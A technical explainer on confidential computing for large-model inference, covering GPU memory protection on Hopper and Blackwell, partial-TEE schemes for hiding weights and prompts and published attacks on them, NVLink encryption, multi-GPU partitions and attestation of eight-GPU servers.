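Confidential VMs encrypt their memory because CPU memory usually sits on separate modules, and an attacker can tap the wiring between those modules and the processor. The wiring between HBM and the GPU is inside the package, where it is hard to reach. Encrypting GPU memory and protecting it against tampering would also use up a significant amount of its capacity and bandwidth, Volos and colleagues argued. The lost bandwidth would hurt most during decode, which depends on reading the weights quickly.

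Some papers on performance misdescribe how the H100 protects its memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that confidential mode keeps data and weights encrypted "in GPU memory", but the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues say that the HBM is not protected, although the firewall does protect it from the host.

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when they wrote. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of model weights, says that both Hopper and Blackwell keep weights in HBM as plaintext because encryption would slow every memory access too much. Nertney's white paper covers only Hopper. *CloakLM*'s account is more plausible, so when planning a Blackwell system it is safer to assume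 plaintext HBM unless NVIDIA documents HBM encryption for that product.

Because the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, an attacker who gets past either the firewall or the VM's own security may be able to copy the weights directly. The GPU also has to overwrite any leftover data before another customer can use the memory, whereas deleting the key would be enough if the memory were encrypted. When the VM's driver frees memory during normal operation, it sends signed wipe commands to SEC2, which checks the signatures so that the host cannot change what gets erased.

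### Why other GPUs are locked out too

The firewall blocks other GPUs much as it blocks the host. Gu and colleagues explain that one GPU cannot directly access another's protected region because the connection between them is untrusted. GPUs in an ordinary server can read and write each other's memory over NVLink, which makes fast all-reduces possible. With the firewall in place, each of eight H100s has its own protected region, and the GPUs cannot directly combine their partial results.

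NVIDIA originally planned to use bounce buffers here as well. The sending GPU would encrypt its data and place it in the small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU would copy the data from there and decrypt it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and a server with eight GPUs has 28 pairs. Nertney acknowledged in 2023 that this arrangement reduces throughput. The first software releases did not support it, and Gu and colleagues could attach only one confidential GPU to a VM on their eight-GPU server.

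The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 160 all-reduces per token, with 14 rounds in each. For each token of the hospital's summary, every GPU would therefore have to encrypt, stage and send 2,240 pieces of data, and decrypt as many from its neighbour.

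## Can part of the model stay outside the trusted environment?

Protecting eight GPUs is difficult, so a smaller protected area would be attractive if it worked. An operator could run the model on one protected GPU and keep most of the weights encrypted outside it, loading them when needed. Alternatively, a small TEE could handle only the sensitive steps and send the heavy arithmetic to ordinary GPUs, whose memory the operator can read.

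### Streaming encrypted weights

Qwen3.5-397B is a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 397 GB, more than twice the memory of a B200. Asad and Grunseid measured close to 10 GB/s for large transfers over the protected link between the CPU and one B200. At that speed:

- moving all the weights takes 397 ÷ 10, or about 40 seconds
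- moving the weights for one token takes 17 ÷ 10, or 1.7 seconds

A 500-token summary for a single user would therefore take about 14 minutes, not counting computation. Filling the GPU's own memory with part of the model would roughly halve this time. The VM must encrypt the weights again for every transfer, because the counter that blocks replay attacks prevents it from resending the same encrypted copy.

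Batching helps when many tokens can share one load. During prefill, a 10,000-token record will probably need nearly every expert, but a single 40-second pass could serve all 10,000 tokens, at 4 milliseconds each. Batching helps less during decode because each user's next token may need different experts. With 256 users, the server would load the whole model at almost every step. It would produce about 6.4 tokens per second in total, compared with 0.6 for one user, but each user would wait 40 seconds per token. A 500-token summary would take more than five hours. Streaming might suit overnight processing of many documents, but not a conversation.

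More GPUs would add links, but three B200s can already hold all of these weights, so there would be no need to stream them. Streaming can also leak information. If the encrypted experts are on the host's disk, the host can see which ones the VM fetches, and the choice of experts depends on the text.

### Slalom: untrusted GPUs for the multiplication

Sending out the arithmetic avoids moving the weights. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) proposed this for image classifiers running in SGX enclaves. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in these models, and in VGG16 the nonlinear steps took only about 1.5% of it on a single CPU thread. Slalom's enclave therefore sends every matrix multiplication to a GPU and does the rest itself. Because the operator controls the GPU, the enclave has to hide each input and check each result.

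Slalom rounds all values to integers and calculates modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. It uses the prime 2²⁴ − 3, but this example uses 101. As before, the input is (3, 1), W has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 5), and the correct answer is (10, 8).

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks random noise, say (57, 88), and multiplies it by W. The result is (466, 497), or (62, 93) modulo 101.
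2. The enclave adds the noise to the input and sends the GPU the sum, (60, 89).
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and gets (476, 505), or (72, 0) modulo 101.
4. The enclave subtracts the stored (62, 93). This leaves (10, −93), which is (10, 8) modulo 101.
5. To check the answer, the enclave uses a secret vector, say (7, 3). It has already multiplied W by this vector to get (17, 43). It now compares 10 × 7 + 8 × 3 with 3 × 17 + 1 × 43. Both equal 94, so it accepts the answer.

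The masked input (60, 89) reveals nothing about the original, because any input could produce it with some equally likely noise vector. This holds only if the enclave uses each noise vector once. The check in step 5 is Freivalds' test. If the GPU had altered its result so that step 4 gave (10, 9), the first sum would be 97 and the check would fail. A wrong result passes only if its error happens to cancel out when multiplied by a vector hidden from the GPU.

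The test also takes little computation. Multiplying a vector by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes about 67 million multiplications, while one test takes 16,384. Slalom runs the test twice per layer, and Tramèr and Boneh calculate that a 50-layer network would accept a wrong result less than once in 22 billion attempts. With both masking and checking, Slalom achieved 4 to 11 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave.

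These speedups don't count the preparation. Multiplying the noise by W takes the enclave as much arithmetic as the original product would have, so Slalom does this work earlier but doesn't reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the method for data that arrives at irregular intervals, but a busy inference server would have few quiet periods in which to prepare. The GPU also needs W in readable form, so Slalom hides the input, but not the weights, from the operator.

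### Why attention and nonlinear steps resist masking

The subtraction in step 4 works because multiplying a sum by W gives the sum of the separate products. Nonlinear steps do not have this property. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is −3 and the noise is 5, the GPU computes ReLU(2) = 2. Subtracting ReLU(5) = 5 gives −3, but the correct answer is ReLU(−3) = 0.

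Attention is difficult for another reason. It multiplies queries by keys, and the model computes both from the prompt. Suppose a query of 3 has noise 5 and a key of 4 has noise 2. The GPU computes 8 × 6 = 48, which breaks down as:

(3 × 4) + (3 × 2) + (5 × 4) + (5 × 2) = 12 + 6 + 20 + 10

The TEE needs the 12 but can prepare only the 10 in advance, because the two middle terms contain the secret values. Calculating those terms takes more work than multiplying the query by the key directly. Attention therefore usually stays in the TEE with the KV cache, and the TEE's work grows with the length of the text.

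### What exposed layers give away

Several groups proposed protecting models installed on customers' devices by keeping only the most sensitive part of each model in a TEE. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes on image classifiers.

The attacker starts with a public model of the same design, copies in whatever weights the scheme exposes, and trains the result on answers from the protected model. The number of answers must be less than 1% of the number of examples in the original training set. The table compares the stolen copy's accuracy with the accuracy the attacker achieves when the whole model is hidden. Both are averaged over three models and four datasets.

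| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Relative accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28× |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers; it disguises the others | 4.28× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03× |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the nonlinear layers | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; it rescales the others | 3.76× |
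| TEESlice | Small parts trained on private data | 1.23× |
| Full protection | The whole model | 1.00× |

For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, hiding the first four layers reduced the copy's accuracy only from 95.9% to 93.9%, while hiding every layer reduced it to 19.9%. The exposed layers are useful because the owner had fine-tuned a public model. Private training changes all the layers, including the exposed ones, and the public version is a good starting point for the hidden ones. Hiding more layers did not reliably fix this. When Zhang and colleagues hid AlexNet's layers from the last one backwards, matching full protection required running 100% of the computation inside the TEE for two datasets and 39% for the other two.

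TEESlice, their own design, leaves a public model outside the TEE and keeps inside it the small added parts, which are the only parts trained on private data. This works well for a fine-tuned model. A frontier model that a company trained from scratch has no public version to leave outside. An attacker would have no public version to start from either, so the figures above probably overstate the danger for such a model.

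### Disguising the weights of language models

Recent schemes for language models mostly give the GPU all the large matrices in disguised form. For example, TransLinkGuard shuffles them, and ArrowCloak shuffles and rescales their columns and adds a mask. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, 2025) keeps more of the model in the enclave, which runs the nonlinear layers, attention-head projections, feed-forward transformations and fine-tuned adapters, while the GPU does the remaining matrix multiplications on encrypted data. Because attention and feed-forward matrices make up most of a language model, this split may leave the enclave with much of the computation. All three schemes aim to protect weights on a device that the attacker owns.

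Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published disguises use only four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank mask, which is a matrix built from a few vectors. None of these operations hides the direction of the columns well. Tripling the column (2, 4), for instance, gives (6, 12), which points the same way. An attacker can therefore match disguised columns to similar ones in the public model and undo the shuffle. If a scheme keeps changing its secrets, the attacker compares several disguised versions to remove the mask.

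Zhou and colleagues ran this attack on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the disguise, compared with 91.1% when the weights were fully exposed and 62.5% when they were fully hidden. A new disguise that also mixes rows and columns reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to 62.2%, but Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack to it and make no general claim of security. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack that breaks ArrowCloak by exploiting its low-rank structure.

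A dense random mask would hide the weights much better. But the TEE would have to calculate the mask's effect on every input, which takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication it was offloading.

The same problem gives designers a reason to reuse noise. TransLinkGuard has to mask some intermediate values to keep the shuffle hidden from the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 128-token prompt. The first token took 187 seconds to appear with fresh noise and 3.61 seconds with random mixtures of a few stored noise vectors.

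This shortcut breaks the protection because all mixtures of the ten stored vectors lie in the same ten-dimensional space. In a simulation of the scheme, Saini and colleagues fed zeros to the masking step so that it returned only noise. About a dozen samples were enough to map the space and build a filter that removes the noise. They then sent vectors containing a single 1 to see where the shuffle put each position. The attack took about 6.2 minutes per layer, or about 3.3 hours for all 32 layers. For a 405-billion-parameter model, it took about 101 minutes per layer.

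This attack needs no public version of the model, so training from scratch does not prevent it. Reused noise also defeats the result checks in SOTER and TSQP, another weight-hiding scheme. Both systems mix test inputs, whose answers are already known, into the real data. An attacker who has mapped the space can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

### Hiding prompts from the operator

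Schemes that protect only prompts are easier to build because they can leave the weights readable. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier et al., 2026) adapts Slalom to language models running partly in an Intel TDX VM. It replaces Slalom's modular arithmetic with ordinary floating-point numbers and random noise, which avoids the accuracy lost by rounding weights to integers. An attacker who read the GPU's inputs could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy when no noise was added, but did little better than guessing common tokens when it was. *SpliTEE* was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on the CPU in TDX, and at most 43% faster than Slalom adapted to the same task.

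The tests used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The formal privacy guarantee is also weaker than these results suggest. It covers one masked operation, but a real request repeats such operations for every layer and every new token. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this and say that covering them all would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that aims to hide prompts and responses from the cloud provider and the weights from the client. The client's confidential VM handles attention, the KV cache and the choice of each token. The provider's GPUs hold the readable weights and multiply them by masked inputs. Tests covered models of up to 70 billion parameters. Token reconstruction fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%, and the output was identical to the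 unprotected model's.

Talaria's masks appear weaker than these results suggest. The VM builds each mask by mixing the rows of a fixed matrix that the provider knows. If the matrix had the single row (1, 2), every mask would be a multiple of (1, 2), such as (5, 10). Masking the input (3, 1) would then give (8, 11). The provider could double the first number and subtract the second, which gives 5 for both the masked and the original input, whatever multiple the VM chose. Real masks use many more rows, but still fewer than the input has dimensions, so some combinations always pass through unmasked. Adding rows would reduce the leak but increase the work of removing the mask. The three attacks that Huang and colleagues tried all predate Talaria, so their failure is not strong evidence that the masks are safe.

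Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. Batan Arachchige and colleagues make the same assumption. Neither design addresses a provider that returns false results, although Freivalds' test could in principle detect them.

TwinShield aims to protect both prompts and weights, and it sends attention to the GPU too. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that its protection for attention is an ad hoc mixture of scaling and shuffling that has no security proof and is open to algebraic attacks. This objection is serious, given what happened to the weight disguises.

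### Would any of this work at frontier size?

For a frontier model, the traffic alone would be a problem. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 layers, the feed-forward part of each layer would require the TEE to send out a vector of 8,192 numbers, receive two of 28,672, send one of 28,672 and receive one of 8,192. At 16 bits per number, this is about 16 MB per token over all the layers, or 164 GB for a 10,000-token record. The CPU would have to mask or unmask every number and also calculate attention over the whole record. With a mixture-of-experts model, the TEE would also have to send the GPUs the choice of experts for each token, which would reveal the routing to the operator.

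| Scheme | Intended to hide from the operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Inputs | Sound if each noise vector is single-use, but the preparation is too slow for a busy server |
| *SpliTEE* | Prompts | Promising at 4 billion parameters, with a limited formal guarantee |
| Talaria | Prompts and responses | Tested at 70 billion parameters, but the masks look unsafe |
| TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | Weights | Broken |
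| *SecureInfer* | Weights | Leaves much of the work in the enclave |
| TwinShield | Prompts and weights | Attention lacks a security proof |

None of these schemes is a practical way to run a frontier model while hiding both the prompts and the weights. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, hiding the prompts would be enough, and an improved version of *SpliTEE* might eventually do that. A closed model's weights must be hidden too, which requires a larger trusted area.

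Splitting also has little speed advantage where confidential GPUs are available. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 240 tokens per second without any protection and 18 with the insecure shortcut, a loss of more than 90%. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% when they kept a whole model inside a confidential H100. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude confidential GPUs from their study because the schemes they examine are for devices that lack them. A data centre that can buy confidential GPUs would do better to put the whole model inside the boundary, even if that takes eight of them.

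## How are several GPUs in one server joined inside one boundary?

In confidential mode, each GPU blocks the others from its protected memory, so eight H100s cannot combine their partial results in the usual way. NVIDIA has released two designs that solve this. On Hopper, one confidential VM controls all the GPUs and the switches between them, and the GPUs exchange unencrypted data. On Blackwell, hardware encrypts the traffic between the GPUs.

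In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, GPU A has the partial result (6, 3), GPU B has (4, 5), and both need the sum, (10, 8). GPU A's numbers leave its package and travel over NVLink to an NVSwitch, then over NVLink to GPU B. They do not pass through the CPU's memory, so the host's operating system has no buffer to read them from. However, someone who taps the wiring, someone who controls the switch, or another customer with a GPU on the same switch might still see them.

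### Protected PCIe gives one customer the whole server

NVIDIA first planned for GPUs to pass encrypted data to each other through their copy engines, but this could slow some workloads, according to the introduction to its verification tool for multi-GPU servers. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode instead treats NVLink as trusted and lets the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over it.

One confidential VM receives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches. Data still crosses PCIe encrypted, through bounce buffers, which explains the mode's name. Verma and Drean describe this as isolating the GPUs as a group instead of encrypting the connection between them.

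Programs can use direct access between GPUs in Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists the CUDA calls that enable this access as supported in that mode, but unsupported when a VM has a single confidential GPU. A copy between two GPUs fails if it would have to go through host memory.

No other customer can see the activation, because no other customer has a GPU on the fabric (the network of links and switches). The switches handle the activation in plaintext, so they become part of the trusted computing base. Attestation in this mode therefore covers the switches' configuration as well as the GPUs', according to NVIDIA's announcement of the release.

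That announcement lists the removal of NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance. This trades security for performance, yet the announcement also tells customers that they "don't need to make a trade-off between performance and security". The person who answered a customer's question in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, was more candid and called the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

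Protected PCIe also requires the operator to put every GPU in the server into that mode and give them all to one VM. The only other confidential setup NVIDIA supports puts every GPU into ordinary confidential mode and gives each one to a separate VM. A customer whose model would fit on four H200s therefore has to take all eight, and the operator cannot rent out the other four.

### What else the Hopper mode rules out

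In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) limits Protected PCIe to air-cooled HGX servers, its standard eight-GPU design, with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches. Several software features are missing too:

- NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduces and similar operations, is the only supported communication library. Direct transfers between GPUs work over NVLink but not over PCIe.
- CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, does not work. Inference engines often run one process per GPU, so an engine whose own all-reduce code relies on this sharing has to use NCCL instead.
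- NVIDIA's profiling tools do not work, which makes slowdowns harder to diagnose.
- The multicast functions, which let a switch copy one message to several GPUs, are unavailable.
- The software cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running.

Protected PCIe encrypts only the PCIe traffic, and it doesn't replace the keys for that traffic while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it or its key. To get new keys, an operator has to shut down the VM and start another, which for an inference server means reloading the whole model.

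NVIDIA also warns that transfers will fail if the initialization vectors run out, and advises restarting the VM. The warning is puzzling because a counter that used all 96 bits would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second. Perhaps part of the number identifies the channel and only the rest counts messages.

### What could an attacker read on Hopper?

Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who can intercept traffic on the NVLink connections or at the switches may be able to read or change what the GPUs send one another. In the second stage of the ring all-reduce described earlier, each of the eight GPUs passes on seven of the eight completed pieces, so an attacker who saw everything GPU A sent would have seven-eighths of the final sum. For the remaining eighth, the attacker would have a partial sum that lacked only the next GPU's contribution. In the 70-billion-parameter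 model, the attacker would get this data 160 times per token.

Each H100 connects to all four switches, so its traffic is split among them. If the split is even, someone who controlled one switch would see about a quarter of everything the GPUs exchange, and someone who tapped a single wire would see less.

The *SpliTEE* tests showed that an attacker can often reconstruct prompts from intercepted, unmasked numbers like these. An attacker on NVLink could also alter the values. If the attacker changed GPU A's (6, 3) to (6, 4), GPU B would compute (10, 9) and continue, because plaintext traffic has no authentication tag that GPU B could use to detect the change.

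The answer on NVIDIA's forum confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but gave three practical obstacles:

1. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode its signals is probably much harder to obtain than equipment for PCIe.
2. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert a probe.
3. The probe might disturb the signal enough to slow the server or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

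These obstacles would stop a casual intruder, but they are weaker against the server's operator, the party that confidential computing is meant to keep out. The operator owns the server and can modify the board before any customer arrives. A remote hospital would also have trouble noticing the third problem, since it would see only slower answers, which have many ordinary causes.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list taps on PCIe and the memory bus among the attacks covered, but not taps on NVLink. Verma and Drean treat anything that leaves a chip as exposed, and Protected PCIe does not meet that standard.

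How much this matters depends on which attackers the hospital wants to keep out. Protected PCIe still keeps out an administrator who has full control of the host's software, though the hospital must also trust four switch chips and their firmware. That may be enough if the hospital already accepts that the hardware may not stop a physical attacker. If it wants protection from someone who can open the server, it should not use this mode.

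### Blackwell encrypts the link itself

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink, which works at or near the link's full speed, according to an answer in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The activation's journey then looks like this:

1. GPU A computes (6, 3) in its protected memory.
2. GPU A's NVLink hardware encrypts the numbers as they leave.
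3. The switch forwards a message whose contents it cannot read.
4. GPU B's NVLink hardware decrypts the numbers, and GPU B adds them to its own.

An attacker who taps the wire or compromises the switch now sees only ciphertext, so the hospital no longer has to trust the switch with plaintext. The copy engine also doesn't have to prepare each message, so the GPUs avoid the extra step that led NVIDIA to give up encryption on Hopper.

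The switch can still drop or delay messages. It also has to read each message's destination, so it can presumably detect which GPUs communicate, when, and roughly how much they send.

Asad and Grunseid say the NVLink traffic is protected against both reading and tampering, and that NVIDIA's full name for the feature is Multi-Party Trust NVLink encryption. They measure speed and assume the security guarantee holds, so their study is not independent evidence that it does.

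The feature reached customers some time after the GPUs did. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed support for only one confidential Blackwell GPU per VM. A user on the forum who started a confidential VM with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear. A later message in the thread confirmed that a server with eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption under NVIDIA's driver version 590. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and HGX B300. Rubin racks connect far more GPUs over NVLink.

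### How do the GPUs agree on keys?

Much less is public about NVLink keys than about PCIe keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a key exchange between the driver and a GPU, but none between two GPUs. The forum user who could not get NVLink working also reported finding no public documentation of NVLink encryption.

There are at least two plausible designs. The driver already has a secure session with every GPU in the VM, so it could generate the NVLink keys and send them out. Alternatively, the GPUs could check one another's certificates and agree on keys directly. The white paper does not indicate which method NVIDIA uses, and it leaves other questions open:

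| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Does each pair of GPUs have its own key, or do all the GPUs in a VM share one? | With a shared key, one compromised GPU could expose all the traffic, and the GPUs must never use the same counter value twice between them |
| How does a GPU confirm that another GPU belongs to the same VM? | A host that could slip in a GPU of its own would receive readable data |
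| Which cipher protects the link, and does it detect replayed messages? | Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from resending an old message |
| How often do the keys change? | Eight GPUs exchange far more data over NVLink than over PCIe |

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out. If this applied to NVLink on Blackwell, it would answer the third question, about the choice of cipher. But they also explain in the same white paper that Protected PCIe leaves NVLink unencrypted, so the statement cannot be literally true of every mode it covers.

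Gu and colleagues sketch the staged exchange described earlier, with a key for each pair of GPUs. They studied the H100, so their account does not describe Blackwell. Encryption in the link hardware would make the staging step unnecessary.

The second question in the table matters most, because even a perfect cipher can't protect the data if the wrong GPU has the key. NVIDIA may well have solved this problem, but an outside researcher could not confirm that from the white paper. The hospital therefore has to trust NVIDIA on this point, as it does with the company's closed firmware.

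### Why the switch can no longer do arithmetic

An NVSwitch can multicast messages as well as forward them. NVIDIA used multicast in an all-reduce method called MultiShot, which cuts latency to as little as a third of the ring method's. In a ring, the GPUs have to stay synchronized at every step.

A switch can also do the addition, which is called in-switch reduction. GPU A would send it (6, 3), GPU B would send it (4, 5), and it would return (10, 8) to both. NVIDIA has long offered this on the InfiniBand switches that connect separate servers, where it halves the amount of data transferred. NVSwitches have a version too.

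In-switch reduction cannot work on ordinary ciphertext. AES-GCM encrypts a number by flipping each bit where a secret pad has a 1. If GPU A sends 6 and GPU B sends 4, both encrypted this way, adding the two ciphertexts generally does not give a value that decrypts to 10.

1. GPU A's pad is 3. In binary, 0110 combined with 0011 gives 0101, so GPU A sends 5.
2. GPU B's pad is 10. In binary, 0100 combined with 1010 gives 1110, so GPU B sends 14.
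3. The switch adds 5 and 14 and gets 19.
4. A GPU that knew both pads and removed them from 19 would get 26. The correct answer is 10.

If the switch adds numbers whose bits were flipped by encryption, flipping the bits back does not generally give the correct sum, because addition carries digits from one column to the next. The switch also has no key, so it could not create a valid authentication tag for the sum, and the receiving GPU would reject even a correct total. NVIDIA could give the switch the keys, but the switch would then have access to the plaintext and the hospital would have to trust it again.

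A switch can multicast an encrypted message because it can copy the message without decrypting it. But if every pair of GPUs has its own key, only one receiver can decrypt each message, so the sender has to encrypt a separate version for each receiver. If all eight GPUs shared a key and kept their counters synchronized, they could in principle all decrypt the same message.

Encryption does not explain every case, because multicast is also unavailable in Protected PCIe, where the switches handle plaintext and could easily copy or add it. NVIDIA's operations guide lists six multicast calls that return an error in that mode, but gives no reason. The cause could be a restriction in the driver or in the GPU's access checks. If so, NVIDIA might be able to restore multicast in a later release. In-switch reduction on encrypted traffic would be much harder to restore.

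Confidential mode also blocks multicast on the B200. Asad and Grunseid give the example of a routine in FlashInfer, a library of GPU code for inference, that merges an all-reduce with the normalization step that follows it. In confidential mode, the software has to use a version without multicast. CUDA programs use the same multicast functions for in-switch reduction, so they lose that too. The GPUs then have to do all the copying and adding themselves, which slows communication.

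### Sharing one B300 server between customers

Encrypting NVLink also makes it more reasonable for customers to share a server. If a switch sent one customer's activations to another customer's GPU, that GPU would receive plaintext on Hopper. On Blackwell it should receive ciphertext it cannot decrypt, provided the keys stay within each customer's VM.

Yin and Wang (2026) believe *The Serialized Bridge* contains the first public measurements of this arrangement. They work at Phala, which offers confidential computing services, and had access to a server with eight B300s for a limited time. The server has two NVSwitches, compared with four on Hopper. Before a customer's VM starts, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the fabric into partitions, which are groups of GPUs that can communicate with one another.

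Fabric Manager offered 15 partitions on this server: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Setting up or removing a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. The table shows how far the tests got.

| Arrangement | What worked | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, two GPUs | CUDA started, each GPU could access the other directly, and the driver reported NVLink encryption | All-reduces with NCCL |
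| One customer, four GPUs | All four GPUs reported healthy links to one another | CUDA programs and NCCL |
| One customer, eight GPUs | Fabric Manager listed the partition | CUDA programs, direct transfers and NCCL |
| Two customers at once, two GPUs each | Each VM saw only its own two GPUs, with confidential mode on and healthy links | All-reduces with NCCL |
| Two customers at once, four GPUs each | Both VMs started and their GPUs passed attestation | CUDA programs |

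Software faults outside the GPUs caused most of the gaps in testing. For example, a problem with the container software held up the four-GPU test, and outdated information in Fabric Manager blocked the eight-GPU test. Other teams have since filled the largest gap. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 across all eight GPUs of a confidential B300 server, so the full-size arrangement works.

The two-GPU test achieved 510.4 GB/s from one GPU to the other over NVLink. This is about 45 times the 11.26 GB/s that Yin and Wang report for the protected link between the CPU and a GPU with a single CUDA context, though they call the difference two orders of magnitude. GPUs in the same partition can therefore exchange activations without being slowed by the bounce buffer. When NVLink was disabled, NCCL fell back on ordinary network software and reached only about 10 MB/s.

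Yin and Wang did not repeat the test with confidential mode off, so the 510.4 GB/s figure does not show how much encryption reduces bandwidth. They also caution that their main figures come from single runs. Single runs are enough to show that encrypted NVLink is fast, but not to detect a difference of a few percent.

There is less evidence for isolation between customers. Two VMs ran side by side, and neither could see the other's GPUs or the network cards that the host uses to manage the switches. This shows that the partitions work when no one attacks them. Yin and Wang report no attempt by one VM to reach the other's GPUs, or by a dishonest host to change the routes. Fabric Manager runs on the host, and customers cannot yet verify it through attestation.

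Because partitions come in fixed sizes, a customer may have to take more GPUs than a model needs. Kimi K2.6 needs about 640 GB in practice at 4 bits, slightly more than two B300s can hold, so a customer running it would take a partition of four. Two such customers could share a server, but a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode could serve only one. Kimi K3's files would fit on six B300s, but there is no partition of six, so a customer would need all eight.

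The two four-GPU partitions are the two halves of the server. If an operator gives one GPU in each half to a small customer, six GPUs remain free, but a customer who needs four has to wait because neither half is entirely free. Operators will therefore want to pack small customers into the same half. Yin and Wang also recommend checking the fabric's state before starting each VM, because leftover settings from an earlier partition caused errors in later ones.

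Whether an operator can offer these partitions also depends on the software. Yin and Wang report that NVIDIA documents all four sizes as supported. But according to the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's Confidential Containers architecture, which runs confidential workloads under the Kubernetes cluster manager, version 1.0.0 requires a VM with more than one GPU to receive every GPU in the server. Version 1.1.0 adds multi-GPU support for the B300 without announcing any change to that rule, so an operator on this platform should plan for one multi-GPU customer per server. Yin and Wang avoided the restriction by using dstack, a different system for launching confidential VMs.

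The table below compares the two multi-GPU designs with a single confidential GPU. In all three modes, the hospital also has to trust the CPU and the software inside the confidential VM.

| Mode | Other parts trusted with plaintext | Encrypted links | GPUs per customer's VM | Main features lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidential GPU (Hopper or Blackwell) | The GPU | PCIe | 1 | Direct transfers between GPUs |
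| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Eight GPUs, four NVSwitches and the NVLink wiring | PCIe only | 8 | Multicast, in-switch reduction, memory sharing between processes, key replacement while running |
| Multi-GPU confidential mode (Blackwell) | The GPUs in the VM | PCIe and NVLink | 2, 4 or 8 with partitions; all 8 under NVIDIA's container rules | Multicast and in-switch reduction |

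## How can a user check a machine made of many devices?

Eight valid GPU reports show that eight genuine GPUs exist somewhere and run approved firmware, but not that the GPUs are in one server, attached to the confidential VM answering the hospital, or connected only to one another. Suppose an operator owns two servers. Server A processes the hospital's records on GPUs with protection switched off, while server B is set up correctly. If the operator sends the hospital the reports from B's GPUs, every signature is valid and every measurement matches, but the records are exposed on A.

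A verifier therefore has to establish six things before anyone releases a record or a key.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each device is genuine | A signature that leads back to the manufacturer's root certificate | Software imitates a GPU |
| The firmware is approved | Measurements that match reference values | A GPU runs old firmware with a known hole |
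| The modes agree | The mode that each GPU and switch reports | One unprotected GPU receives a share of every layer |
| The evidence is fresh | The verifier's nonce in each signed report | A report from before a downgrade passes |
| The devices belong to the VM | An encrypted session between the VM's driver and each GPU | The operator borrows reports from another server |
| The topology is right | Trustworthy information about links and routes | Traffic reaches a device outside the group |

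A verifier can confirm genuineness, firmware, mode and freshness by examining one device at a time. The other two claims are about relationships between devices, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

### A full check of an eight-GPU server

In this example, a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode has eight GPUs and four switches, and a key service holds the key to the model's weights. Steps 2 to 5 follow NVIDIA's *Architecture*, which outlines the company's verification tool for these servers. The tool runs inside the VM, so the other steps add what a remote key service needs.

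1. The key service sends the VM a nonce.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is set up for confidential computing.
3. Each GPU signs a report that includes a nonce. A verifier checks its signature, certificates, revocation status and measurements, as for a single GPU.
4. If all eight GPUs pass, the four switches go through the same process.
5. The tool checks that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement, then marks the GPUs as ready for work.
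6. The VM generates a key pair. It computes a hash of the key service's nonce, the device reports and its new public key, and asks the CPU for a signed report, called a quote, that contains this hash.
7. The key service checks the quote's signature and the measurements of the VM's software. It then recomputes the hash, to confirm that this VM supplied these device reports.
8. The key service encrypts the weight key to the VM's public key.

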